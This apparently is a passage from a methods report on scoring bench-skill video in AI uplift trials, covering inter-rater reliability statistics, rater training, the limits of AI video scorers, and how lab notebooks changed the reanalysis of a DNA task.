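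Publishing the two-by-two table for each error code is safest, because readers can then calculate any statistic they like. The table also gives a measure of agreement that readers can understand without statistical theory. In the dye example, both raters marked only 10 of the 20 errors that at least one of them marked. *Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome* reports this measure alongside kappa, and separately reports agreement that a behaviour did not occur. The study kept codes with a middling kappa if either figure passed 90%. That rule would be too lenient for laboratory work, because almost any rare error would pass it. In the dye example, the raters' agreement that no error occurred is 180 out of 190, or 95%.

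### Matching errors in time

Agreement is easy to calculate in the dye example because both raters judged the same 200 opportunities. Raters who watch freely and mark errors as they notice them have no shared list of opportunities. If rater A logs a touched bench at 12:31 and rater B logs one at 12:33, someone has to decide whether they saw one error or two.

Holle and Rein, in *EasyDIAg*, call this the linking problem. Their software, written for studies of gesture, divides the length of each overlap between two marks by the length of the longer mark. It links the pair with the greatest overlap first and works down to a threshold that the user sets. If rater A marks an error from second 10 to second 14 and rater B marks one from second 11 to second 15, the overlap is three seconds out of four, or 75%. The software would count this as one event seen by both raters if the threshold were 60%,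 but as two events, each seen by one rater, if it were 85%. Each mark can be linked to only one other, because earlier programs that allowed several links tended to overstate agreement.

Many bench errors last only a moment, so it makes more sense to match raters' marks by when the errors happened. Jung, Böttge and colleagues (2025), in *Does proper flossing performance translate into effective plaque removal?*, filmed 37 adults flossing, a small manual skill that people often get wrong. Raters' marks for momentary events matched if they fell within two seconds of each other. Kappa was 0.85 for whether the floss reached the gap between two teeth, 0.66 for whether it moved up and down, and 0.49 for whether it lay properly against the tooth. At the bench, raters would presumably agree better on whether someone changed a pipette tip than on whether the plunger moved smoothly.

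A team should choose the matching rule before it compares any marks. In *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems*, three observers had a kappa of 0.126 across 140 events. The researchers then dropped every event shorter than 16 seconds, the cut-off that gave the highest kappa, and reached 0.21 with 85% agreement. Choosing the cut-off this way makes the agreement figures hard to interpret. A bench trial couldn't use the same cut-off anyway, because it would exclude nearly all the pipetting errors.

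Free marking also complicates kappa, because nobody logs the moments when both raters saw nothing. One cell of the table is therefore empty, and the usual formula doesn't work. Holle and Rein estimate kappa with an iterative method instead. The dye task allows a simpler method, in which raters tag every error with its tube and step. Two marks match when their tags match, and the missing cell is the number of the reference protocol's 90 steps that neither rater tagged. Times are still useful for finding the clip, and for errors that belong to no step, such as a sleeve passing over an open tube.

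### Agreement on rating scales

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for error codes but not for a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 matters much less than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight according to its size:

- weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

In weighted kappa, linear weights count a two-point disagreement as twice as bad as a one-point disagreement, and quadratic weights count it as four times as bad. In the University of York's example, a doctor and a health visitor rated the health of 366 patients on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. The university's notes advise researchers to choose the weights in advance and say which they used.

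For total scores, such as the 5-to-25 bench total, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It divides the variance between performances by the sum of that variance and the variance that raters add. Koo and Li (2016) list ten forms of the ICC in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* and ask researchers to specify which one they report. Five cover most of what a bench study would need. In the table, P is the variance between performances, R is the variance due to some raters being harsher than others, and E is the remaining variance, including one rater's particular dislike of one performance. The last column assumes that P is 9, R is 3 and E is 4, and that there are two raters for the forms that average ratings.

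| Form | Formula | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, single | P ÷ (P + R + E), with R and E inseparable | Each recording has its own raters | 0.56 |
| Agreement, single | P ÷ (P + R + E) | One rater's score counts, and different raters score different recordings | 0.56 |
| Consistency, single | P ÷ (P + E) | One rater scores everything, so harshness affects all recordings alike | 0.69 |
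| Agreement, average of k | P ÷ (P + (R + E)/k) | The average of k raters counts, and the raters vary between recordings | 0.72 |
| Consistency, average of k | P ÷ (P + E/k) | The same k raters score every recording | 0.82 |

The same scores therefore give values from 0.56 to 0.82. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* sets out Koo and Li's bands, by which 0.56 is moderate (0.5 to 0.75) and 0.82 is good (0.75 to 0.9). Reporting 0.82 would be misleading if a single rater then scored most of the trial. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-rater forms. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, as it is here, some raters are harsher than others, and more training might fix that.

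In a large trial, raters usually divide the recordings among themselves, with some overlap. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that older guides ignore this arrangement, and that researchers often analyse such data as if every rater had scored everything. They also argue that a team should nearly always treat its raters as a sample from a wider pool, because readers want to know whether other competent raters would have given similar scores.

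Both kappa and the ICC depend on the participants as well as the raters. If the participants were all beginners and the variance between them (P) fell from 9 to 3, the single-rater agreement ICC would drop from 0.56 to 0.30, even though the raters were as good as before. A pilot that mixes novices with experienced technicians will therefore make the scale look more reliable than it will be in a trial of novices. The team can use the mixed group to check that the scale distinguishes novices from technicians, but should calculate reliability from the novices alone.

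### More raters or more tasks

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

- reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging the scores of two raters raises it to 0.67, four to 0.80 and eight to 0.89. The gain shrinks from 0.17 for the second rater to 0.09 for the last four combined. The formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first and make independent errors. Raters who watch the same footage can share errors, and averaging their scores cannot recover details the video doesn't show, such as a dial reading hidden by a hand.

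Raters are only one source of noise in the scores. A participant may do well on a dye task but poorly on a cell task, or may perform worse one day after sleeping badly. Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores into parts due to the participant, the rater, the task, the occasion and their combinations. A first study estimates the size of each part, and a set of calculations called a decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters, tasks or occasions.

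Leaving out occasions for simplicity, the formula for comparing participants who all do the same t tasks, with the same r raters scoring everything, is:

- reliability = P ÷ (P + PT/t + PR/r + E/(t × r))

P now stands for how much participants differ in general skill. PT is how much their relative standing changes from task to task, PR is how much raters differ about particular participants, and E is the remainder. Suppose P is 4, PT is 6, PR is 1 and E is 5.

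| Design | Viewings per participant | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One task, one rater | 1 | 0.25 |
| One task, four raters | 4 | 0.35 |
| Two tasks, two raters | 4 | 0.46 |
| Four tasks, one rater | 4 | 0.52 |
| Four tasks, a different rater for each | 4 | 0.57 |

For the same amount of viewing, four tasks are much better than four raters, because extra raters don't reduce the error from PT. These numbers are invented, and if PT were small and PR large, extra raters would help more. But a large PT is plausible in laboratory work, since surgeons' ratings on one operation did not predict how their patients fared after a related one. Extra tasks help only if the trial is meant to measure laboratory skill in general. If it is meant to test whether AI helps people dilute dye, the raters' time would be better spent on more attempts at the dye task.

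Surgeons have used this approach on video. *Development and initial validation of an instrument* describes a scale for ERCP, a procedure in which a doctor passes a flexible camera down to the bile duct. Differences in the doctors' skill accounted for 43.55% of the variance in scores, so more than half came from other sources. The overall coefficient was 0.67.

### Results from surgery

The broadest evidence on surgical raters is *Reliability of Observational Assessment Methods for Outcome-based Assessment of Surgical Skill*, in which Groenier, Brummer and colleagues reviewed 247 papers containing 491 estimates of reliability. They found a pooled kappa of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.89) and pooled raw agreement of 84% (71% to 96%).

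| Instrument | Pooled kappa | Pooled raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 0.82 | 84% |
| Rating scales | 0.79 | 69% |
| Other, here pass/fail decisions | 0.61 | 100% |

Pass/fail decisions have the lowest kappa but the highest raw agreement. Each figure comes from a different set of only two studies, and the confidence interval for raw agreement extends to 120%, which is impossible. The comparison between instruments is therefore weak, and Groenier and colleagues decline to conclude that checklists are more reliable than rating scales.

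Even the overall figures come from only 14 of the 247 papers, because the others didn't give enough information to pool. Those 14 may well be better than average, since a team that reports its methods fully has probably taken care over them. Anthony Gallagher, who develops yes/no metrics, co-wrote the review and five of the 14 papers.

The review's criticisms of method are more useful than its averages. Nearly two thirds of the papers did not make clear whether the raters had any training, and 78% gave no clear measure of statistical uncertainty. For 40% of the checklist estimates and 50% of the rating-scale estimates, the researchers used a correlation or Cronbach's alpha, which show whether scores rise and fall together. If one rater gives three participants 12, 15 and 18 and another gives them 9, 12 and 15, the correlation is perfect although the two raters never give the same participant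 the same score.

Groenier and colleagues want an agreement-based reliability of at least 0.90 for instruments used in high-stakes decisions, and only 14% of the estimates reached it. That standard is for decisions about individuals, such as whether a surgeon may practise. A trial compares averages over many people, so it can use a less reliable instrument, but it then needs more participants.

Gallagher, Ryu and colleagues show in *Inter-rater Reliability for Metrics Scored in a Binary Fashion* that raters can agree closely when they work at it. Ten shoulder surgeons, in five fixed pairs, scored videos of 44 trainees repairing a shoulder joint. For each video they answered yes or no to 122 items, covering 45 steps and 77 possible errors. Agreement averaged 93% and was at least 84% on every video.

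This is raw agreement, however, and no trainee had more than 13.5 errors (an average of two raters' counts). For a trainee with five errors, a rater who marked none would still be right on 72 of the 77 error items, or 94%. The team knew about this problem and left out errors it had never seen novices make, but that removes only some of the agreement that comes from leaving items unmarked.

Agreement also fell sharply as trainees made more errors (correlation −0.86), and it was significantly lower for the group with ordinary training than for the best-trained group. In an uplift trial, raters may agree less about novices than about trainee surgeons, because novices make many errors. If AI reduces errors, scores could also be less reliable in the internet arm than in the AI arm.

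### Training raters and showing them examples

The best test of a short training course found no clear benefit for agreement between raters. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to training or no training. The training was a seven-minute video that defined the terms on each form and described what deserved a high or a low score. Everyone then scored ten videos of trainees tying a stitch. The trained surgeons had higher ICCs on a simple line scale (0.71 against 0.46), a checklist (0.46 against 0.33) and a global rating scale (0.71 against 0.61), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Training did not improve the validity of the scores either.

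All three differences favoured training, but the trial can't rule out a worthwhile effect because each surgeon would have needed to score about 60 videos to give it enough statistical power. It also tested very little training. Gallagher's raters had an eight-hour meeting, scored four full-length practice videos and held several conference calls about their disagreements. Nobody knows how much this preparation contributed to their 93%, because the study had no untrained raters for comparison. The checklist in Maniar's trial was the least reliable of the three tools, so a yes/no format evidently doesn't produce agreement on its own.

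An alternative is to put the examples into the form itself. *A video anchored rating scale leads to high inter-rater reliability* (Patnaik, Anton and Stefanidis, 2020) describes a form for rating keyhole stitching, with short clips of poor, average and excellent work for each item. Four students, four people with intermediate experience and three senior surgeons scored 15 videos without any training, and their ICC was 0.98.

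That number is the reliability of the average of all 11 raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.82, which is still good. The ICC was 0.84 among the students, 0.96 in the intermediate group and 0.94 among the surgeons. If these are also for group averages, the reliability of a single rater was only about 0.57 among the students, compared with 0.86 in the intermediate group and 0.84 among the surgeons. The students were therefore less consistent than the overall figure suggests, although Patnaik and colleagues conclude that less experienced raters matched the experts.

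The team also chose videos that ranged from very bad to very good, which raises any ICC. It did not test the form with and without clips on the same videos. The group's earlier study without clips found an ICC of 0.68 between novices and experts, but the raters were different. Still, clips are cheap to make and probably help. For the bench scale, they could show the difference between a smooth plunger stroke and a jerky one better than a written description.

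### Raters who are not specialists

Experienced biologists are expensive, and few will want to spend weeks watching videos of beginners. Students could do much of the scoring if their scores are good enough. Patnaik and colleagues had an objective score for each video, based on the stitch's speed, accuracy of placement and security. The surgeons' ratings correlated with it at 0.84, the intermediate group's at 0.81 and the students' at 0.69. They also cite a study in which trained non-specialists scored bladder examinations about as reliably as specialists. In another study they cite, novices scored stitching comparably to experts but watched nearly 14 videos on average before they felt confident.

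Some surgical researchers have had crowds of online workers score videos. *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance* (Deal, Scully and colleagues, 2020) compared the crowd's scores from video with those of surgeons who had been in the operating theatre. Any gap could come from the raters' different expertise or from watching on video rather than live. *Concordance between expert and nonexpert ratings* (Reddy, Kendrick and colleagues) used a better design for separating causes, in which 13 surgeons, five of them experts in evaluation, scored both full-length and shortened versions of the same six operations.

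Crowdsourced raters are a poor choice for an uplift trial because of privacy and security. A small group of trained students seems more practical. They could code visible events, such as a missed tip change, while a biologist judges whether the procedure was sound.

### Raters can agree and be wrong

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. All of them will miss an error that the camera can't capture, such as a slightly loose tip. Raters who learned from the same person may also share a misunderstanding, such as counting deliberate reverse pipetting as an error.

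The dye example gives a rough estimate of how many errors both raters missed. B marked 10 of A's 16 errors, or 62.5%. If B catches 62.5% of all errors, B's 14 marks imply a total of about 22, of which the two raters found 20. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that every mark is a real error and that the raters miss errors independently. In practice, both will tend to miss errors that are hard to see, so the true total is probably higher.

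Even correct scores may measure something that doesn't affect the result. After Jung and colleagues showed people how to floss, the participants' median technique score rose from 2.0 to 2.83 out of 3, but the improvement in plaque removal was small and not statistically significant.

A team can measure raters' accuracy directly by staging some recordings. A technician can prepare dye samples while making scripted errors, with a balance under the tube to confirm the volumes. Because the team knows which errors were made, it can count how many each rater catches and how many each reports that didn't happen. Staged errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so raters will probably do a little worse in the trial.

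### A procedure for a bench study

A team could proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Pilot the form.** Film about ten people who resemble the trial's participants, and have every rater score all of them. Rewrite or drop items on which the raters often disagree.
2. **Make training clips.** Use the pilot footage and staged recordings to show each error code and each level of the rating scale. Include borderline cases, because raters need to settle on where the line is.
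3. **Test the raters.** Before they see any trial footage, have them score staged recordings that they haven't seen. Set the pass mark in advance, as a share of errors caught and a limit on false marks. A single accuracy figure won't do, since a rater who marks nothing would score well on it.
4. **Share out the recordings.** Give each rater masked recordings from both arms, in equal proportions and random order. Have a second rater independently score a random fifth of them, without either rater knowing which. In a trial the size of Active Site's, a fifth of the first dye attempts would be about 31 recordings with 2,790 steps. With agreement like that in the dye example, this would pin kappa down to within about 0.06 either way, or somewhat less precisely once the team allows for errors clustering within participants. Rare codes need a larger sample.
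5. **Check for drift.** Raters may become stricter, more lenient or more careless over time. Jung and colleagues retested their rater halfway through and found little change. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule*, which used interviews and not video, tracked kappa in three-month periods over a year. Two raters can also drift together, in which case their agreement will stay high while their standards change. To catch this, slip staged clips in among the real recordings at regular intervals. If a rater has drifted, retrain them and have them rescore everything since the last good check, for both arms.
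6. **Settle disagreements.** Have a third rater, who doesn't know the participant's arm, decide the cases on which two raters differ, and add each decision to the coding rules. Calculate kappa from the original scores, since agreement after discussion will always look better. If only a fifth of the recordings had two raters, use the first rater's original scores for all of them in the main analysis, so that every recording gets the same treatment.

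## Scoring video with AI models

Human raters would need about 77 hours to watch one dye attempt from each participant in a trial the size of Active Site's, and years to watch all the video. AI models that accept video could do some of this work. They can already follow the broad course of an experiment but are much worse at noticing what went wrong.

### How automatic scoring works

Most systems do some version of the following:

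1. **Find objects and actions.** The system locates hands, tubes and tools in each frame, and labels short actions such as pressing a plunger.
2. **Match the actions to the protocol.** Pressing the plunger, putting the tip in the dye and releasing the plunger together make up the step "draw dye".
3. **Look for deviations.** Omitted steps and steps in the wrong order show up when the system compares its list of steps with the protocol. Wrong handling is harder to catch, because the right step appears in the right place and only the movement is off.
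4. **Report the result.** This can be a score, a list of errors with times, or a written comment.

Early mistakes carry over. If the system misses a quick mix at the first stage, it will report an omitted step at the third.

Older systems use a separately trained model for each stage. Newer ones often use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. They give it the video and the protocol and prompt it to list the deviations. Bacharidis and Argyros distinguish recognising that a given clip contains a mistake from detecting when a mistake happens in a long recording. Scoring a trial requires detection, which is harder because nobody has cut the footage into clips beforehand.

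### Recognising a step is easier than detecting an error

In *FineBio*, the better of two models named the right step in 90.2% of frames, in videos of people who did not appear in its training footage. It was less precise about when steps began and ended. Its score for finding steps fell from 97 out of 100 to 73 when a match required 75% overlap in time instead of 10%.

However, the team re-recorded any run in which someone made an unrecoverable mistake or did the steps in the wrong order. A model trained on the remaining 14.5 hours can learn what normally comes next, which helps it name steps but could make it worse at noticing when a novice does something else. The 90% figure therefore does not show how well the model would detect errors.

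*ExpVid* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with 7,800 questions about 390 videos from a journal that publishes filmed experiments. The best model chose the correct order of steps 87% of the time, but when the researchers cut a step out of a clip and asked which one was missing, no model got more than 27% right. Fifteen undergraduates with no relevant training got 46% on the same task. They are an odd baseline, though, because they scored 17.5% on naming tools, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

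Some of the models' success at ordering steps had little to do with the video. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 80% of those questions right with no footage and 86% with it, so it could evidently answer most of them from how experiments usually go. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not reliably help. In the cases that Xu and colleagues examined where reasoning made the answer worse, the model had followed the most logical workflow instead of the video. This would be a serious problem in an uplift trial, because novices often do things that make no sense.

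### Systems that watch the bench

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes smart glasses that guide a scientist through an experiment. The glasses send five- to ten-second video segments to a vision-language model, which compares them with a written protocol and warns the wearer about deviations such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong incubation time.

Seven researchers recorded more than 200 sessions of real laboratory work, most two to ten minutes long. Five experts marked the steps and errors in each. Experts then scored four general models' answers about the videos from 0 to 5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 for writing out the protocol shown in a video. The leading models scored only about 2 for identifying errors.

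The team then trained its own model on these sessions, *FineBio* and published demonstration videos. It detected errors with over 90% accuracy in footage held back from training. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of clips that contained an error, because a model that never flagged one could still score well if errors were rare, and much of the training footage shows people working correctly. The system flagged real errors in a few demonstrations at the bench, too few to give an error rate.

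Researchers at Stanford and Princeton have worn the AI-powered smart glasses in early pilot tests, according to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. Stanford lists the technology as a "Lab Prototype". A trial that used such a system only for scoring would have to run it on recordings afterwards, because live warnings would change the work being measured.

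*Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) reports the most informative test for a trial team. (Proteomics is the large-scale study of proteins.) A scientist carried out 28 experiments with 421 steps on camera and made 70 mistakes on purpose. A system built on Gemini 2.5 compared each video with the protocol and listed the deviations. It caught 74% of the mistakes (recall), but only 41% of its flags were correct (precision).

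If each mistake affected one step, 70 of the 421 steps contained a mistake and 351 were correct. The system would then have caught about 52 of the 70 mistakes and raised about 75 false alarms, or one for every five correct steps. Its accuracy was 77%, lower than the 83% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

The system caught 91% of omitted steps, but only 53% of errors in how a step was done and 38% of changes in order. Skowronek and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to fast actions, since the model received only one frame per second. Missing fast actions may also help explain the high figure for omissions, because a model that reports an omission whenever it fails to spot an action will catch nearly all real omissions but also report many that didn't happen.

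The results could overstate how well the system would work in an uplift trial, because the team developed and tested it in the same laboratory, and a scientist's deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than a beginner's real ones. On the other hand, Gemini 2.5 is now well behind the best models, and the system improved when the team switched to a newer model during development. Each report took about two minutes and cost less than a dollar, so a trial could run several models over the same footage.

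### Results with newer models

There seems to be no public test of how well late-2026 models detect errors in real bench video. The closest is *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well AI can generate short videos of laboratory procedures. Eight video generators each made clips for 204 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and human raters judged the clips against checklists that covered, for example, whether each required action happened.

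GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores for the eight generators had a correlation of 0.98 with people's, but a model can rank eight averages correctly while misjudging many individual clips. GPT-5.6 Sol was also too lenient, especially with poor work. It gave the best generator 46 out of 100 and the worst 22, while people gave them 44 and 3.

Such leniency could hide an effect in an uplift trial. If the internet arm does worse work and the scorer overrates bad work more than good work, the measured gap between the arms will shrink. But the clips were artificial and only seconds long, so the problem may be larger or smaller with real novices.

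Another recent test suggests that models are still weak at the visual part of the job. *VIALS* (2026) tests models on interpreting still images of the kind biologists see at work. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right 26.5% of the time. About 90% of the failures involved misreading the image, such as miscounting or mismeasuring.

### Automatic rating in surgery

Surgical researchers have worked on automatic skill rating for longer. Many systems use JIGSAWS, a public dataset in which eight surgeons use a surgical robot to stitch, tie knots and pass needles on a bench model. With so few surgeons, an AI model can learn to recognise a particular surgeon's habits instead of skill. Accuracy usually drops on surgeons who were not in the training data.

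Kiyasseh and colleagues (2023), in *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*, used footage from three hospitals on two continents and found that their system could still judge the quality of surgeons' needle work at hospitals that had not supplied its training footage. This result is encouraging, but the system judged short, well-defined actions filmed by a robot's own camera, whereas a lab bench has more clutter and no standard view. Just as the study tested its system at other hospitals, a trial team should test any scoring model on people and rooms that it did not use to develop the model or its prompts.

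### Where models go wrong at the bench

Several of the difficulties are the same ones that human raters face, but models usually cope with them less well.

**Transparent liquids and containers.** *FineBio*'s participants used water in place of every reagent, and the model confused adding wash buffer with adding ethanol because the movements were so similar. Only the container and the preceding steps distinguished the two. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), a system for controlling laboratory robots, needed special training images to handle transparent labware, reflections and overexposure. Large printed codes on the tubes would help a model as much as a person, as long as no hand covers them.

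**Small volumes.** The difference between 300 and 350 microlitres in a pipette tip is a few millimetres of liquid, which may span only a handful of pixels. In the ExpVid tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52% on questions about quantities without the footage and only 65% with it. The model got most of its score by choosing plausible numbers, which a scorer shouldn't do. Weighing the liquid on a balance is still the better way to check volumes.

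**Blocked views and fast movements.** A hand often covers the pipette tip or the dial just when it needs to be visible. Extra cameras help only if the model uses their footage. *FineBio* recorded with five other cameras besides the head-mounted one, but its baseline models used only the head-mounted view. Basic hand actions in that dataset last 0.9 seconds on average, and a model that samples one frame per second has a 50% chance of missing an action that lasts half a second.

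**Examples of real errors are scarce.** Bacharidis and Argyros found only about a dozen datasets from 2018 to 2025 suitable for studying mistakes, and two of those add artificial mistakes to existing footage. The 620 physics videos that Zou and colleagues collected are a promising source because they show students working without help, with their natural mistakes and wrong sequences left in. But the annotations describe steps, objects and interactions, so somebody would still have to mark the errors. An uplift trial's own pilot footage may be the best material available.

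A four-hour session contains 1,440 ten-second segments. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 14 false alarms per session, or about 86,000 over all the footage from one camera position in a trial like Active Site's. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take nearly 480 hours. Running the model only on the dye attempts and other critical steps would be better.

### When the scorer shares the assistant's mistakes

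An AI scorer creates a further risk in an uplift trial because the trial is testing another AI. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, so the argument here is based on reasoning alone.

In the dye attempt, the chatbot told a participant to add 350 microlitres to three tubes instead of 300. If the scorer is the same model, or a closely related one, and works out the volume for itself, it may also arrive at 350. It would then pass all three tubes, and the participant's error count would fall from seven to four. If a participant in the internet arm made three similar errors after reading a bad web page, those errors would still be counted, so the chatbot's mistake would make the AI arm look better by comparison.

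Even a scoring model that has the correct protocol could be biased, because it may fill in what the video doesn't show with what it predicts. People who follow a chatbot's advice will probably work in ways that a related model would predict, so the model may mark their steps as correct more often when a hand blocks the view.

Choosing a scorer from a different company only partly solves the problem. Active Site's AI arm already had models from three leading companies, so few strong models from other companies remain, and companies train their models on much of the same text. It matters more that experts define the correct procedure in a reference protocol, including every volume and tolerance, and that the model only describes what happened. The team can also search the trial's chat logs for wrong advice, stage recordings in which a technician follows it, and check whether the scorer detects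 the errors. The person who searches the logs shouldn't also be a blinded rater.

### Dividing the work between models and people

Given these results, a model shouldn't produce a trial's final scores on its own. It could still save raters a lot of time by finding the moments worth watching. A defensible arrangement would work like this:

1. **The model marks candidates.** It goes through each step of the reference protocol and gives a time and one of three answers: done correctly, possible deviation or can't tell. The last two both count as flags. The team sets the model to flag generously, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see an error that the model passed over.
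2. **People judge the clips.** Blinded raters watch the flagged clips and apply the error codes.
3. **People also judge a random sample of unflagged steps.** This measures what the model missed. The team mixes these clips with the flagged ones and hides the model's comments, so that raters don't simply go along with it.

Suppose that 153 participants each make one dye attempt with 90 steps and seven errors, and that the model performs as well as the one Skowronek and colleagues tested.

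| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 790 | 2,690 | 3,480 |
| Not flagged | 280 | 10,010 | 10,290 |
| Total | 1,070 | 12,700 | 13,770 |

Fewer than a quarter of the flags are correct, a lower precision than in the original test, because errors are rarer here. Raters who watch all 3,480 flagged clips and 1,000 unflagged ones, at 20 seconds each, will need about 25 hours instead of 77.

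The raters don't know the numbers in the "Not flagged" row, but they can estimate them. If they find 27 errors in the sample of 1,000, about 2.7% of the unflagged steps contain an error, or 280 in all. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 190 to 400, so the model caught somewhere between 66% and 81% of the errors. The estimate for the whole trial is:

- total errors = errors confirmed among the flagged steps + (unflagged steps × share of sampled unflagged steps with an error)

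This estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the sample is random and the raters are right. A worse model leaves more errors among the unflagged steps, which makes the estimate less precise. Without the sample, a model that missed half the errors would make the participants look more skilled than they are.

The team should draw a separate sample for each arm, because the shared-mistake problem would cause the model to miss more errors in the AI arm. With 500 clips from each, the team could detect a large difference between the arms in the errors the model missed, but not a small one. A sample of 500 could still easily contain no rare errors.

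The team should also fix the model's version, the prompt and the threshold for flagging before it scores any trial footage. Companies update and withdraw their models, and a change during scoring could affect the arms' scores differently if their recordings come in at different times. If the model runs on a company's servers, the consent form has to say so. An open-weight model on the team's own computers would avoid both problems, though the best open models are some months behind the leading ones.

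## Comparing video, lab notebooks and participants' own reports

Raters need other records to explain what they see on video, for example to find out where a wrong volume came from. Active Site collected every kind of record in the table below except video.

| Record | What it captures | When | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Whatever happens in view of a camera | During the work | Hands hide the dial, equipment breaks down, reasons stay invisible |
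| Lab notebook | Plans, amounts and observations that the participant chose to write down | Before, during or after the work | Gaps, entries written from memory, plans that look like results |
| Instrument files | Readings and times from, for example, a plate reader | Automatically, at each use | Mislabelled samples, nothing about work done elsewhere |
| Material requests | What the participant asked for | Before the work | People request things that they never use |
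| Chat and search logs | Questions, answers and pages viewed | Automatically, during sessions | Nothing about other devices, or about whether anyone followed the advice |
| Surveys and interviews | Opinions, reasons and behaviour that no device recorded | Afterwards, sometimes weeks later | Forgetting, embarrassment, errors that the participant never noticed |

Even the automatic records have gaps. Active Site's monitoring software logged which programs and windows participants had open and for how long, but a window can be open without anyone reading it. When Hong and colleagues counted the images that participants uploaded to chatbots, they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because its exported data did not include files. They found that 60% of the AI arm uploaded images, so the true share is at least that high.

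Instrument files are good for checking what participants claim. In Active Site's RNA task, participants handed in the machine's raw data file along with their results, and staff verified the results.

### How notebooks changed the diagnosis at Active Site

In November 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of Active Site's DNA task that used participants' notebooks. In the planning part of the task, participants chose DNA fragments from a bank of mostly irrelevant ones and chose a method for joining them. In the hands-on part, they joined the fragments at the bench.

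Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues coded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the right DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. Because the requests show which fragments people had available but not which they used, the drop from 56 to 12 may not mean that most people had a good plan and failed at the bench, as it first appeared.

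Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded everyone by the fragments in the notebook entry for their last attempt. By this measure, 27 people had used the wrong fragments, including the four whose requests were already wrong. Four more had used the right fragments but the wrong method.

| AI arm, DNA task | Coded from requests | Coded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
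| Wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Right fragments, wrong method | Not coded | 4 |
| Plan that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 44 seemed to have a workable plan when judged by their requests, but only 17 did when judged by their notebooks. The other 31 could not have succeeded however good their technique, which weakens the case that poor hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Some of the 17 may also have made planning errors, such as using the wrong temperature, so they can't all count as failures of technique.

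The 41% is also imprecise, since it comes from only 29 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%. It may not apply to the other 31, because people who chose the right fragments may have been more careful in general. If the 31 had been given a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 13 more successes, or 25 in all. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the 31 would have failed at the bench even with such a plan.

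Coding only the last attempt can also hide an execution error that led to a planning error. A participant might start with the right fragments, spoil the reaction through clumsy handling, conclude that the fragments were wrong and switch to others. The notebook for the last attempt would show the wrong fragments but not the earlier mishandling. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened.

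A notebook also cannot prove that the chatbot was at fault, so Rodriguez and colleagues turned to the transcripts, in which the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, because many people failed at a step that requires no manual skill. However, the notebook figures cover only the AI arm. Recoding the internet arm in the same way would show whether people without AI chose their fragments any better.

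Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step partly because notebooks made it easy to verify. Participants usually write down which fragments they used, but they don't record pipetting errors such as letting the plunger snap back.

### Notebooks that repeat the chatbot's plan

A notebook entry can be wrong even when the participant is honest. A participant might paste the chatbot's procedure into the notebook in the morning, work from it, and never note what went differently. The entry for tube 13 would read 100 microlitres however much the participant actually dispensed. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in uplift trials, so this argument is based on reasoning.

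A chatbot can write a procedure for the participant's own 15 tubes, in the past tense if asked, and the result could look just like a record of the work. People have long copied procedures from manuals, but those are generic. If raters counted protocol deviations from notebooks alone, participants in the AI arm might seem more careful only because their notebooks were tidier.

An edit history helps to expose copying because it records when each piece of text appeared. If 400 words appear at once at 9:05 and the camera shows the first pipetting at 9:40, the text is a plan. If it also matches the chat log word for word, it was clearly copied from there. An entry that grows by a line every few minutes, with an occasional correction to a volume, more likely describes real work. The history shows when an entry was typed, which may be long after the work was done. Someone who types up the whole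 session at 11:55 is relying on memory. Active Site kept its notebooks in Google Drive, which can store earlier versions of a document, but Hong and colleagues don't mention using them.

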